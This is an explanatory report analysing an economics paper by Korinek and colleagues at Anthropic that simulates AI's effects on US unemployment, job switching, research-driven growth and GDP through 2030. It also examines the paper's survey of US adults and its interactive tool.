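People also leave jobs by choice, and they quit more often when work is easy to find. In the model, 55 percent of normal quits rise and fall with the previous month's chance of finding a job, which matches US data for 2001–19. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers have so few openings that by 2030 they quit only about half as often as usual, so firms have to lay off more people to shrink by the same amount.

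### The matching formula

The number of hires in each group depends on searchers (S) and openings (v):

hires = χ × S × v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

Wouter den Haan, Garey Ramey and Joel Watson proposed this form in 2000. The curvature ι (iota) is 1.27. The efficiency χ (chi) is 0.76, so in a month at most 76 percent of searchers can find a job, however many openings there are, and employers can fill at most 76 percent of openings.

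For a labor force of 10,000 people, a normal month without AI looks like this:

| Number of people or jobs | Cognitive | All other |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 6,000 | 3,616 |
| Unemployed, by previous job | 176 | 208 |
| People leaving their jobs | 38 | 51 |
| Openings | 57 | 79 |
| Searchers, after the discount | 211 | 238 |
| Hires | 38 | 51 |

For cognitive jobs, the formula gives

0.76 × 211 × 57 / (211^1.27 + 57^1.27)^(1/1.27) = 38

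The bookkeeper therefore has an 18 percent chance each month of finding another cognitive job (38/211). A job seeker from the other group has a 21 percent chance of finding work in that group, but the discount lowers the bookkeeper's chance there to 0.17 × 21 percent, or a little under 4 percent. Her total chance of finding a job is about 22 percent a month.

Most studies instead use a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which hires equal a constant times S^α × v^(1−α). This works well near normal conditions, but it can produce more hires than there are openings or searchers. If α is one half and the constant fits the normal month above, a market with ten searchers for every opening would have about 1.1 hires per opening. The formula used in the model gives 0.73. The Cobb–Douglas result can be capped, but Korinek and colleagues found that a cap puts kinks in the simulated paths. The problem matters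 here because the scenarios push both markets far from normal, with too many searchers in one and too many openings in the other.

### What normal times look like

Nearly all the figures for normal times come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. In the model, 3.8 percent of the labor force was unemployed in 2025. The official rate is somewhat higher, at 4.3 percent in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The difference probably comes from people with no previous occupation, such as those looking for their first job. As with the labor share, the change in unemployment in each scenario is a better guide than the level.

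Between 2010 and 2019, 22 percent of unemployed people found a job each month. In a steady state, the number who find jobs must equal the number who leave them, so the monthly rate of leaving is

0.219 × 3.84 / 96.16 = 0.875 percent of workers

This is 10.5 percent a year, rounded to 11, or 0.92 percent a month. The model divides this rate between the groups using the ratio in the survey. Cognitive workers leave at a rate of 0.63 percent a month and other workers at 1.40 percent, which is why normal unemployment is 2.9 percent in the cognitive group and 5.4 percent in the other. The survey's rates for the 2010s are higher, at 0.84 and 1.84 percent, but with a 22 percent chance of finding work, they would put normal unemployment above 5 percent.

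The search discount is based on how often unemployed workers switched between cognitive and other jobs in the 2010s. Among those who found work, 19 percent of cognitive workers and 11 percent of other workers switched groups, or one in seven overall.

These shares depend on how hard it is to cross over, but also on which group is hiring more. Korinek and colleagues separate the two by using odds. If h is the ratio of the other group's hiring rate to the cognitive group's, then

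odds of leaving cognitive work = μ × h = 19/81 = 0.23

odds of entering cognitive work = μ / h = 11/89 = 0.12

Multiplying the two cancels h and leaves μ², so μ = √(0.23 × 0.12) = 0.17. The calculation assumes that crossing is equally hard in both directions, so an accountant who wants to become an electrician faces the same discount as an electrician who wants to become an accountant.

### Making it harder to change occupation

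The modest scenario keeps μ at 0.17, while the substantial scenario lowers it to 0.08 and the extreme one to 0.04. Nobody can estimate the right value yet because AI has not displaced many workers, but the paper gives two reasons to expect less crossing than in the past.

One argument for a lower μ is that some cognitive workers rarely leave cognitive work. Unemployed managers and professionals take a job outside the cognitive group only 10 percent of the time, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.09. But unemployed sales and office workers do so 28 percent of the time, which would give a μ of about 0.3. By Anthropic's own measure, AI covers a large part of the work of both programmers and data entry keyers, so the argument supports a lower μ only if AI mostly displaces the professionals.

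The other reason for lowering μ is crowding, but lowering it for this reason partly counts the same effect twice. Switching occupations is presumably harder when many people look for work at once in occupations that have not yet created the jobs. However, the matching formula already reduces people's chances when openings are scarce, and the posting speed already limits how fast openings appear.

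Because μ is fixed, workers in the model also don't change how they search in response to long unemployment or differences in pay. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, other occupations pay about 50 percent more than cognitive ones, and cognitive employers have stopped hiring. In reality, many analysts would presumably then stop looking for analyst jobs and put all their effort into finding other work.

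### How fast other employers recruit

The posting speed represents how quickly growing occupations can recruit and train people. It is 0.10 in the modest scenario, 0.25 in the substantial one and 0.50 in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues offer no data for these values and don't explain why employers would fill the same proportional shortfall five times as fast in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

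Faster posting creates more openings for displaced workers, which partly offsets the lower μ, but its effect is much weaker. In the extreme scenario, there are about four openings outside cognitive work for every effective searcher by 2030, so further openings would mostly stay unfilled. According to the paper's equations, an unemployed cognitive worker then has a 2.7 percent chance each month of getting one of these jobs. That chance would be about 2 percent with the modest scenario's posting speed and the same number of people out of work, and about 10 percent with the modest scenario's μ.

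Recruiting can also help only up to a limit. At most 76 percent of effective searchers can find a job in a month, and in the extreme scenario each displaced cognitive worker counts as only 0.04 of a searcher. Even with unlimited openings, no more than about 3 percent of these workers could therefore move into other occupations in a month.

The equations and the paper's 2030 results imply roughly these monthly chances of finding work:

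| Unemployed cognitive workers, percent per month | A cognitive job | Another job | Any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Substantial, start of 2030 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Extreme, start of 2030 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The chance of moving to another occupation hardly changes, because the lower μ offsets the larger number of openings. Most of the decline comes from cognitive employers, who advertise fewer jobs in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme one.

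If these chances stayed constant, the average search would last about a year in the substantial scenario and about three years in the extreme one. These searches are much longer than Anthropic's own conversion of μ implies. To turn survey answers into values of μ, Anthropic treats 0.17 as a three-month search, so 0.08 means about six months and 0.04 about 13 months. That conversion reflects only the difficulty of crossing over, not the disappearance of cognitive openings.

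### Unemployment in 2030

| Start of 2030, percent | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

In the modest scenario, the effect on unemployment is too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly changes. In the substantial scenario, the unemployment rate among cognitive workers rises by more than half but stays below the normal rate in other occupations. Employment outside cognitive work rises 4.6 percent.

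Unemployment falls among people from the other group because employers there are short of workers. It drops from 5.4 percent in normal times to below 5 percent in the substantial scenario and to around 4 percent in the extreme one.

The extreme result also depends on how quickly pay for cognitive work adjusts. Total unemployment would be 15.2 percent if pay were very rigid, and 3.1 percent, below its normal level, if pay adjusted every month to clear the market.

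### Who counts as displaced

Anthropic's interactive tool instead shows where workers are in 2030, as a percentage of all workers, apparently leaving out the 3.8 percent who are normally between jobs. In the substantial scenario, the share in knowledge work, the tool's name for cognitive occupations, falls from 62.2 to 59.7 percent. Anthropic describes the other 2.5 percent of all workers as displaced. This consists of 1.8 percent who have moved to other occupations and 0.7 percent who still need to move.

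In the extreme scenario, the share of workers in knowledge work falls to 48.7 percent, according to 葛 (2026) in *程序员转行电工？*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. That means 13.5 percent of all workers have been displaced, made up of 5.2 percent who have crossed over to other work and 8.3 percent who have not. The article describes the 13.5 percent as a share of knowledge workers, but the share of knowledge workers displaced is nearly 22 percent.

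The 13.5 percent figure for "displaced" workers measures the net fall in cognitive employment. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI and finds another office job doesn't add to it, but one who quits and becomes a bus driver does if her employer doesn't replace her. More than 13.5 percent of workers could lose a job. NPR took the figure too literally when it described it as nearly 14 percent of workers losing their jobs to AI, with fewer than half finding new ones.

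The 8.3 percent of workers who still need to move are essentially the increase in unemployment. The paper's figure is slightly lower, a rise of 8.1 percentage points from 3.8 to 11.9 percent, mainly because the tool uses a narrower definition of all workers.

### Compared with past recessions

Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with the last two US recessions, when unemployment peaked at slightly under 10 percent after the financial crisis and about 8 percent in 2020. Those are annual averages, while the model's 11.9 percent is a monthly rate. The actual monthly rate briefly reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, but most of the unemployed then were on temporary layoff, and many soon returned to their old employers. In the extreme scenario, the old jobs no longer exist, and unemployment is still rising when the simulation ends.

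Anthropic's report describes the 17.9 percent unemployment rate for cognitive workers as far above any postwar rate in the United States, but this compares one group with the whole country. Cognitive workers normally have lower unemployment than other workers, so the increase is even more unusual than the level. Their rate rises sixfold, whereas national unemployment roughly doubled in the Great Recession.

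Anthropic used that recession as a benchmark in its March 2026 study of AI and the labor market. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, the study considered a similar doubling of unemployment, from 3 to 6 percent, in the most exposed quarter of occupations. The substantial scenario stops short of that, even though it has a pronounced effect on GDP. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's cognitive group is much larger than the most exposed quarter and includes many less exposed jobs.

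### Compared with displaced workers today

Data on past displacement can show whether the model's job searches are realistic. Every two years, the government surveys people who lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them or abolished their position. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs this way, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had a job, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force.

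If these people had lost their jobs evenly over the three years and found new ones at the average rate of 22 percent a month, about one in ten would still have been out of work. The actual share was a third, which fits a constant 7 or 8 percent chance of finding work each month. That chance would be about 12 percent if we left out people who were no longer looking. Both estimates of the monthly chance are rough, because some people found a job and lost it again, and because the chance of finding work usually falls the longer someone is unemployed.

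The substantial scenario's monthly job-finding rate of 8 percent looks close to what experienced workers already face when they lose a job in ordinary times, although it applies to all unemployed cognitive workers, including those who quit. At the extreme scenario's much lower rate of 3 percent, more than 60 percent of people displaced over three years would still be without work at the end of that period.

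A stronger economy seems to help only a little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 65.7 percent of displaced workers had found new jobs by January 2024 (*Worker Displacement*, 2024), compared with 70 percent by January 2020, just before the pandemic (*Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed*, 2020).

None of these surveys identifies people displaced by AI, and many of the respondents who found work returned to a similar occupation. The surveys support the general idea that displaced workers search for longer than other unemployed people, but they don't show whether μ should be 0.08 or 0.04.

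### What happens when people leave the labor force

In the model, everyone who leaves a job becomes unemployed, and every unemployed person keeps looking until they find work. Nobody retires early, goes back to college or gives up. Much of the past adjustment between occupations came through people entering and leaving the labor force, but the model leaves this out by design to focus on scenarios in which displaced workers have to pass through unemployment.

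This probably makes the unemployment rate too high. In the January 2026 survey, 54 of every 100 displaced people without a job were unemployed and 46 had left the labor force. If the additional jobless people in the extreme scenario split the same way, just as many people would be out of work, but the unemployment rate would be about 8.5 percent instead of 11.9, lower than its peak after the financial crisis.

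Unemployment can fall even as jobs are lost, if people leave the labor force. In the official figures for November 2026, reported in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4 percent as the labor force shrank by 178,000. The economist Dean Baker warned against reading much into a single month, and the report doesn't link the decline to AI. But the unemployment rate alone could understate the damage in the extreme scenario.

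Occupations can also shrink when students see which jobs are disappearing and train for something else. The model instead assigns new entrants to the two groups and the unemployed pool in proportion to their current sizes, even when cognitive employers have stopped hiring.

In a rough calculation assuming a 40-year career, about 9 percent of workers retire between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, and young people replace them. About 62 percent of these newcomers, or 5 to 6 percent of all workers, would normally take cognitive jobs. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by an amount equal to 2.5 percent of all workers, so fewer than half of the newcomers who would normally take cognitive jobs would need to choose another occupation. No experienced worker would have to change occupation, provided that the retirements occurred in the jobs being eliminated.

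The harm would then fall on young people who had prepared for cognitive careers. Massenkoff and McCrory's early evidence is consistent with this, since it points mainly to slower hiring in exposed occupations rather than more layoffs.

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by an amount equal to 13.5 percent of all workers. Even if no young person took a cognitive job for three and a half years, more than half of that reduction would still have to come from people already in those occupations. Some economists who reviewed the draft pointed out that the model doesn't follow these people individually. It can show how many are unemployed in a given month, but not whether the same people remain out of work for years or how much they earn over the rest of their careers.

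## Why faster research adds little growth by 2030

Besides saving on existing work, AI could raise output by speeding up the discovery of new ideas, but in the model this adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, additional research raises GDP by only about half a percent, out of a total gain of 32.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues call the result surprising, but it follows fairly directly from how they connect AI to research.

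### From a larger economy to more ideas

The model has a stock of ideas (A) that makes workers more productive at every task. It grows at the rate

growth of ideas = ν × R / A^2.86

where R is research spending after inflation and ν (nu) is a constant. Doubling research doubles the growth rate at first, because the authors assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work. But new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Once the stock has doubled, it takes about seven times as much research to keep ideas growing at the old rate.

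The exponent comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated that for every 1 percent rise in TFP, research effort has to rise 3.1 percent to keep TFP growing at the same pace. They measured effort as a number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

Korinek and colleagues convert this figure to the model's units in two steps. A 1 percent increase in workers' productivity raises TFP by only 0.6 percent, so they multiply 3.1 by 0.6 to get 1.86. The model also measures research in dollars, and researchers' wages rise 1 percent with each 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas. This adds 1 to the exponent, bringing it to 2.86.

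On the no-AI path, ideas grow 1.67 percent a year. Research spending has to grow 2.86 × 1.67 = 4.8 percent a year to sustain that rate, but GDP grows only 2 percent. The model therefore has research spending rise from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. It uses the same shares in every scenario, so AI increases research spending only by increasing GDP.

### The extreme scenario step by step

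In the extreme scenario, GDP and research spending both end 32.4 percent, or 28 log points, above the no-AI path. That alone would make the stock of ideas grow 1.67 × 1.324 = 2.21 percent a year. But the stock is 0.6 percent larger by then, which makes new ideas slightly harder to find and lowers the rate to about 2.17 percent. The paper reports 2.02 percent because it averages over the preceding twelve months, when research spending was still rising to that level.

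| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, log points above no-AI path | 1.6 | 8.0 | 28 |
| Growth of ideas over the past year, percent (1.67 without AI) | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Stock of ideas, percent above no-AI path | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Eventual gain in the stock if the extra research continued, percent | 0.6 | 2.8 | 10 |

The last row uses the long-run elasticity of ideas with respect to research, which is 1/2.86, or about 0.35. A permanent 1 percent increase in research eventually makes the stock of ideas about 0.35 percent larger, and growth then returns to its old rate. Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous.

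If research jumped by 28 log points and stayed there, the equation implies that half of the eventual 10 percent gain would take about 13 years to arrive. In the scenario, most of the extra research comes too late to matter much by 2030, and more than half of the 0.61 percent gain comes in the final year.

Research in the model is also as hard to automate as the economy as a whole, because researchers use the same mix of tasks as everyone else. That mix includes physical tasks such as construction and transport, which limit how much AI speeds up research. Actual research probably relies more on cognitive work than the average industry, so AI should reduce its cost by more than average. But this alone would not change the result much. If the increase in research were twice as large in logs throughout the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas would still be less than 1.5 percent above its no-AI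 path in 2030.

### Where self-improving AI enters

In the model, new ideas make people more productive, but they don't improve AI or automate any tasks. Each scenario sets the pace of AI improvement in advance. Korinek and colleagues say that the benefits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, are in effect "hard-coded" into the gain per instance.

The 0.61 percent is therefore not an estimate of what self-improving AI would add to the economy. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require such AI, so self-improvement could account for much of the 24-point difference in GDP between the substantial and extreme scenarios. Self-improvement would presumably also widen the range of tasks AI can do, which the scenarios set separately through the affected share.

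Setting AI's progress in advance also rules out runaway growth. In the model, AI can never affect more than the 62.4 percent of labor's tasks that are cognitive. If AI did all of them at no cost, the paper's formula would give a one-time gain that raised TFP to about 2.6 times its no-AI level.

Two of the authors have written about models without this limit. Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones showed in 2019 that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Korinek has since studied the conditions under which automated research leads to an explosion. The scenarios paper acknowledges that it leaves out important feedback between research and automation, and calls its estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound".

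### When better ideas speed up research

Research in the scenarios model feeds back on itself, but weakly. More ideas raise GDP, and a larger GDP pays for more research. If research rises 1 percent for a reason other than higher GDP, ideas eventually rise 0.35 percent. That raises GDP and the research budget by about the same percentage, which adds another 0.12 percent to ideas. Each further increase is smaller, and the total rise in ideas is about 0.54 percent.

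Growth would explode only if each round were larger than the one before. With an exponent of 2.86, that would require each 1 percent increase in ideas to raise research input by more than 2.86 percent. In the scenarios model, it raises research input by about 1 percent.

Self-improving AI could make the feedback much stronger. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the simplest model, in which AI has taken over all AI research. Better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Whether this process explodes depends on how quickly research gets harder. The returns are high enough for an explosion if the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it.

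The US economy as a whole is far from passing this test, since Bloom and his co-authors' estimate implies that TFP grows only about a third as fast as research effort. An explosion would have to start in a field where progress is easier, or in several fields where advances in one speed up progress in the others.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) models the second possibility. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For instance, better AI software might help engineers design better chips, which could run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research, as it does in the scenarios model. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

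In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other fields. The simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The scenarios paper covers only the three and a half years from mid-2026, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But research in Davidson and colleagues' simulation improves the AI that carries out further research, while research in the scenarios paper leaves AI unchanged.

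The six-year figure depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well. AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, but full automation of software research is a much stronger assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work the basic task of measuring whether acceleration would sustain itself once the model includes feedback through the wider economy. It also proposes surveys and field experiments inside AI companies to improve the estimates.

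Another difficulty is how to count AI researchers. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the standard models measure research in a single unit of efficiency, so they don't distinguish between doing the same research more efficiently and becoming able to do new kinds. The distinction matters if some of the work still needs a person. A thousand more AI systems that can run experiments may add little if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

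### When the slowest tasks hold back growth

This kind of bottleneck is central to Jones's own work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit everything else.

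*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the feedback that the scenarios paper leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve both machines and workers at each task, and machines take over a task once they become cheap enough. Some of these tasks are in research, so automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation.

Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to US economic history. They found that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. If firms in the private business sector had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the sector's TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The weakest part of this evidence is the measure of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and call the measurement "heroic".

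Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth is hard to reconcile with the ideas equation in the scenarios model, in which ideas make people 1.67 percent more productive each year at everything they do. They estimate that people have barely become more productive at the tasks they still perform, and that growth comes mainly from handing tasks to machines that keep improving. Korinek and colleagues chose their simpler equation because it gives steady growth without AI. They report that letting ideas improve capital as well would make little difference by 2030, though it would matter more over longer periods. That change alone wouldn't let ideas automate new tasks.

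Adding the missing feedback would not necessarily produce fast growth. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary results, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario of the paper it discusses reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic paper, which Jones also co-wrote, growth reaches 15.4 percent by 2030.

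Bottlenecks alone can't explain that difference, because tasks depend on each other in both models, though more strongly in Jones and Tonetti's. The models differ mainly in the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti derive it from the past behavior of the economy or one of its fastest sectors, while the extreme scenario assumes that AI performs 30 percent of labor's task instances by 2030.

Jones and Tonetti also differ from Davidson and colleagues on the pace of automation. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. That explanation is incomplete because a weak link stops mattering once a machine can do the task, and people who agree about how much bottlenecks matter can still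 disagree by decades about when AI will remove them.

### When investment multiplies AI workers

GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, produces very fast growth without any increase in total factor productivity, so that growth doesn't rely on a general stock of ideas. The model also rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

Bottlenecks are only slightly weaker in GATE than in the scenarios model. Potlogea and Ho report that GATE's default substitution parameter is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

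The growth comes from an AI workforce that can expand much faster than the human one. Companies can build more chips, and research improves both the chips and the algorithms, so the same spending buys more AI labor. In the scenarios model, additional capital, such as data centers, doesn't let AI do new tasks, because the scenario sets the number of automated task instances over time.

GATE also calculates that it would have been worth investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. When Potlogea and Ho added cautious investors and developers who can't capture the full value of their research, investment in the model fell only to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than companies were spending. They aren't sure why the gap is so large, and suggest that the model may be missing something investors can see.

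Slow adoption may be part of the reason faster research adds little growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, businesses still use AI for only 60 percent of the work it can affect. GATE doesn't explicitly model the time businesses take to adopt a technology, so its fast growth depends on quick adoption as well as heavy investment. The scenarios model limits both.

### The reviewers' objection

Some economists who read Anthropic's draft argued that it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic lists this among the unresolved criticisms. It agrees that many of them are limitations of the current model and plans to address many in later versions. In the paper, Korinek and colleagues also say that the effect of research on AI's own abilities deserves further study.

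The problem's seriousness depends on which kind of progress the reviewers meant. If AI itself improves faster than expected, the model can partly represent this with higher values for the affected share and the gain per instance. But it doesn't include how AI improves, so it can't be used to judge whether those values are plausible.

The omission is harder to work around if AI speeds up the rest of science, such as the search for new drugs or materials. In the model, that would require far more research input than a larger GDP can pay for. If AI had doubled effective research input in mid-2026 and kept it at twice the no-AI level, the stock of ideas would be about 5 percent larger by the start of 2030, according to the paper's equation. With ten times as much research, it would be over 35 percent larger, enough to raise GDP by roughly as much as all of AI's effects in the extreme scenario.

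The research effect is small mainly because AI in the model never raises research input by more than about a third. The tenfold case shows that the difficulty of finding new ideas is not enough by itself to keep the effect small. That case is probably too generous, since it assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that laboratories and clinical trials can keep up.

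## The survey of US adults and the interactive tool

Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs for the three scenarios themselves, but they also surveyed US adults about five of the inputs: the affected share, diffusion, the gain per instance, the automation share and the search discount. When they ran the answers through the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario.

### How the survey worked

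The polling company Morning Consult surveyed its online panel between 11 and 23 August 2026, in eight daily samples of about 2,000 people. Some people answered more than once, so Korinek and colleagues kept only each person's first response, which left 10,980 adults. They weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, education, race, region and income. They had tested the questionnaire in three pilots of about 2,000 people each. Morning Consult screened for people who rushed or weren't paying attention.

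Each respondent randomly received questions about either 2027 or 2030. Only the 2030 answers go into the model.

The first question was when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for them. From easiest to hardest, as respondents ranked them, the tasks were:

1. writing routine business emails and documents
2. doing a small business's monthly bookkeeping
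3. preparing a personal tax return
4. drafting and negotiating a routine contract
5. building and maintaining a software product
6. running a scientific study and getting it published
7. running a profitable online business with no employees
8. making a discovery important enough to win a Nobel Prize

The paper gives detailed results for four of them:

| Percent who think AI can do it | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
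|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business emails and documents | 53 | 65 | 75 | 19 |
| A software product | 24 | 38 | 58 | 27 |
| An online business | 19 | 32 | 52 | 32 |
| A Nobel-level discovery | 12 | 22 | 39 | 40 |

The other questions covered how much people would use AI for the tasks it can do, whether it would work alone or with a person, how much time it saves, and how long someone who loses a job to AI would need to find one in a new occupation.

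### Turning answers into inputs

Suppose a bookkeeper takes the survey and gives these answers:

| Question | Her answer | Input to the model |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do by 2030 | Six of the eight tasks | m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.624 = 0.44 |
| How much people will use it | For 25–49 percent of the tasks it can do | d = 0.37 |
| Who does the work | Emails: AI alone. Bookkeeping and tax returns: mostly AI, with workers checking. Contracts: mostly workers, with AI helping. Software: workers alone | ψ = (1 + ½ + ½ + 0) / 4 = 0.50 |
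| Time a suitable task takes with AI | About half as long | a = ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 |
| Time to find a job in a new occupation | 7–12 months | μ = 0.17 × 3/9.5 = 0.05 |

In the first row, the factor of 0.95 accounts for the 5 percent of knowledge work that still has to happen in person, and 0.624 is the share of cognitive occupations in employment. The question about who does the work covers only five of the tasks. The bookkeeper's automation share excludes software because she expects people to do it without AI. In the last row, 9.5 is the midpoint of her answer in months, and three months is the length of a normal job search given in the survey.

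With these answers, AI performs about 16 percent of the economy's labor tasks in 2030. According to the paper's exact equations, GDP would be about 13 percent above its no-AI path if everyone who lost a job found a new one immediately. Unemployment would reduce that gain somewhat. In the substantial scenario, it contributes to a drop in the gain from 8.9 to 8.3 percent.

The tool converts eight tasks to a share of all knowledge work in a crude way. Each task counts for about 12 percent of the total, even though office workers spend far more time on emails and documents than on Nobel-level discoveries. If the bookkeeper decided that AI would win a Nobel Prize by 2030, the model would count another 12 percent or so of all knowledge work as work AI could do.

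The conversion can also create progress that a respondent doesn't expect. Someone who thinks AI can already do four of the tasks and will never do the other four gets an affected share of 0.30 in 2030. But the model starts everyone at 0.14 in mid-2026, so the share more than doubles even though this person expects no improvement.

### The typical answers and what they imply

Korinek and colleagues report these medians and quartiles:

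| Input | Median | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Gain per instance (a) | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 | 0.45 |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 | 0.08 |

The median gain of 0.44 means a task takes about a third less time with AI. The median search discount corresponds to about eight months of looking for work.

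They then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions, and took the median of each result:

| Start of 2030 | Median | Middle half of results | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above no-AI path | 8.6 | 3 to 19 | 8.3 |
| GDP growth over the past year, % | 5.3 | 3 to 10 | 5.4 |
| Cognitive pay, % from no-AI path | +0.6 | −2 to +7 | −0.3 |
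| All other pay, % from no-AI path | +6.4 | +1 to +22 | +5.9 |
| Labor share, % of income | 57.2 | 55 to 59 | 56.1 |
| Cognitive jobs, % change since mid-2026 | −4.2 | −9 to −1 | −3.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 4.6 | 4 to 6 | 4.6 |

The medians are close to the substantial scenario partly because two differences offset each other. The typical respondent expects AI to do much more of the work, 17.6 percent of labor's task instances (0.44 × 0.40), compared with 12 percent in the scenario. But the respondent expects a smaller share of that use to be automation, so AI would do about 8 percent of the tasks alone, compared with 9 percent in the scenario.

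The survey also left out four inputs: the reinstatement ratio, the posting speed, wage rigidity and the capital supply elasticity. The paper sets all four to the substantial scenario's values, which probably makes the results more similar. Wages depend heavily on the capital supply elasticity. With the median answers and full employment, the average wage ends 3.8 percent above its no-AI path if the elasticity is 3, but slightly below that path if it is 1.

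Respondents' opinions are so divided that the median answer describes few of them well. About 30 percent think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it cuts the time by at least half. According to Anthropic, around 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

### Why the tool's page gives a larger GDP gain

On the tool's page, Anthropic puts GDP in the typical respondent's economy at 10 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment at around 5 percent. The paper's figures are 8.6 and 4.6 percent. Rounding could explain the unemployment figure, but not the GDP figure. On a GDP of about $33.6 trillion, the difference in GDP is nearly $500 billion a year.

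The two figures most likely differ because they were calculated differently. One way to find a typical result is to run the model on each person's answers and take the median GDP. Another is to take the median answer to each question and run the model once. The paper's introduction describes the second method, but the table above uses the first.

The second method gives about 10 percent. Entering the five median answers into the exact equations puts GDP 10.8 percent above its no-AI path at full employment. Unemployment would lower this by slightly more than the 0.6 points it subtracts in the substantial scenario, because more people need to change occupation and the search discount is lower. That leaves a little over 10 percent, with unemployment somewhat above 4.6 percent. This explanation is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated the figures on the page.

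The two methods differ because the model multiplies the answers together, and low answers are proportionally further below the median than high answers are above it. Someone at the lower quartile for AI's capabilities has an affected share 55 percent below the median, while someone at the upper quartile has one 34 percent above it. A person who gives one low answer and one high answer therefore tends to get a below-average GDP gain. The methods also include different people, because the median for each question covers everyone who answered it, while the other method includes only people who answered all five.

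### Weak points of the survey

The results are based on 3,259 people, or 30 percent of the full sample, partly because only about half of the sample received the 2030 questions. Roughly six in ten of those who received them are included. The rest skipped at least one question the model relies on or answered "not sure". They may know less about AI or be less certain about its future, and weighting by age or income doesn't necessarily correct for that.

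A larger problem is that the question about time savings sets the gain per instance for 2030 but asks about a task that "today's AI is well suited for". People who expect AI to improve a lot can't say so in their answer. The question also uses examples such as summarizing a document, where AI probably saves more time than on the average task it can affect. These two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

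The median answer to this question is also unstable because it falls almost exactly between "a little less time", which counts as a gain of 0.22, and "about half the time", which counts as 0.69. Korinek and colleagues therefore treat people as spread evenly within each answer category, which gives 0.44. Otherwise, a few respondents could decide whether the median answers imply a GDP gain of 8 percent or almost 14 percent at full employment.

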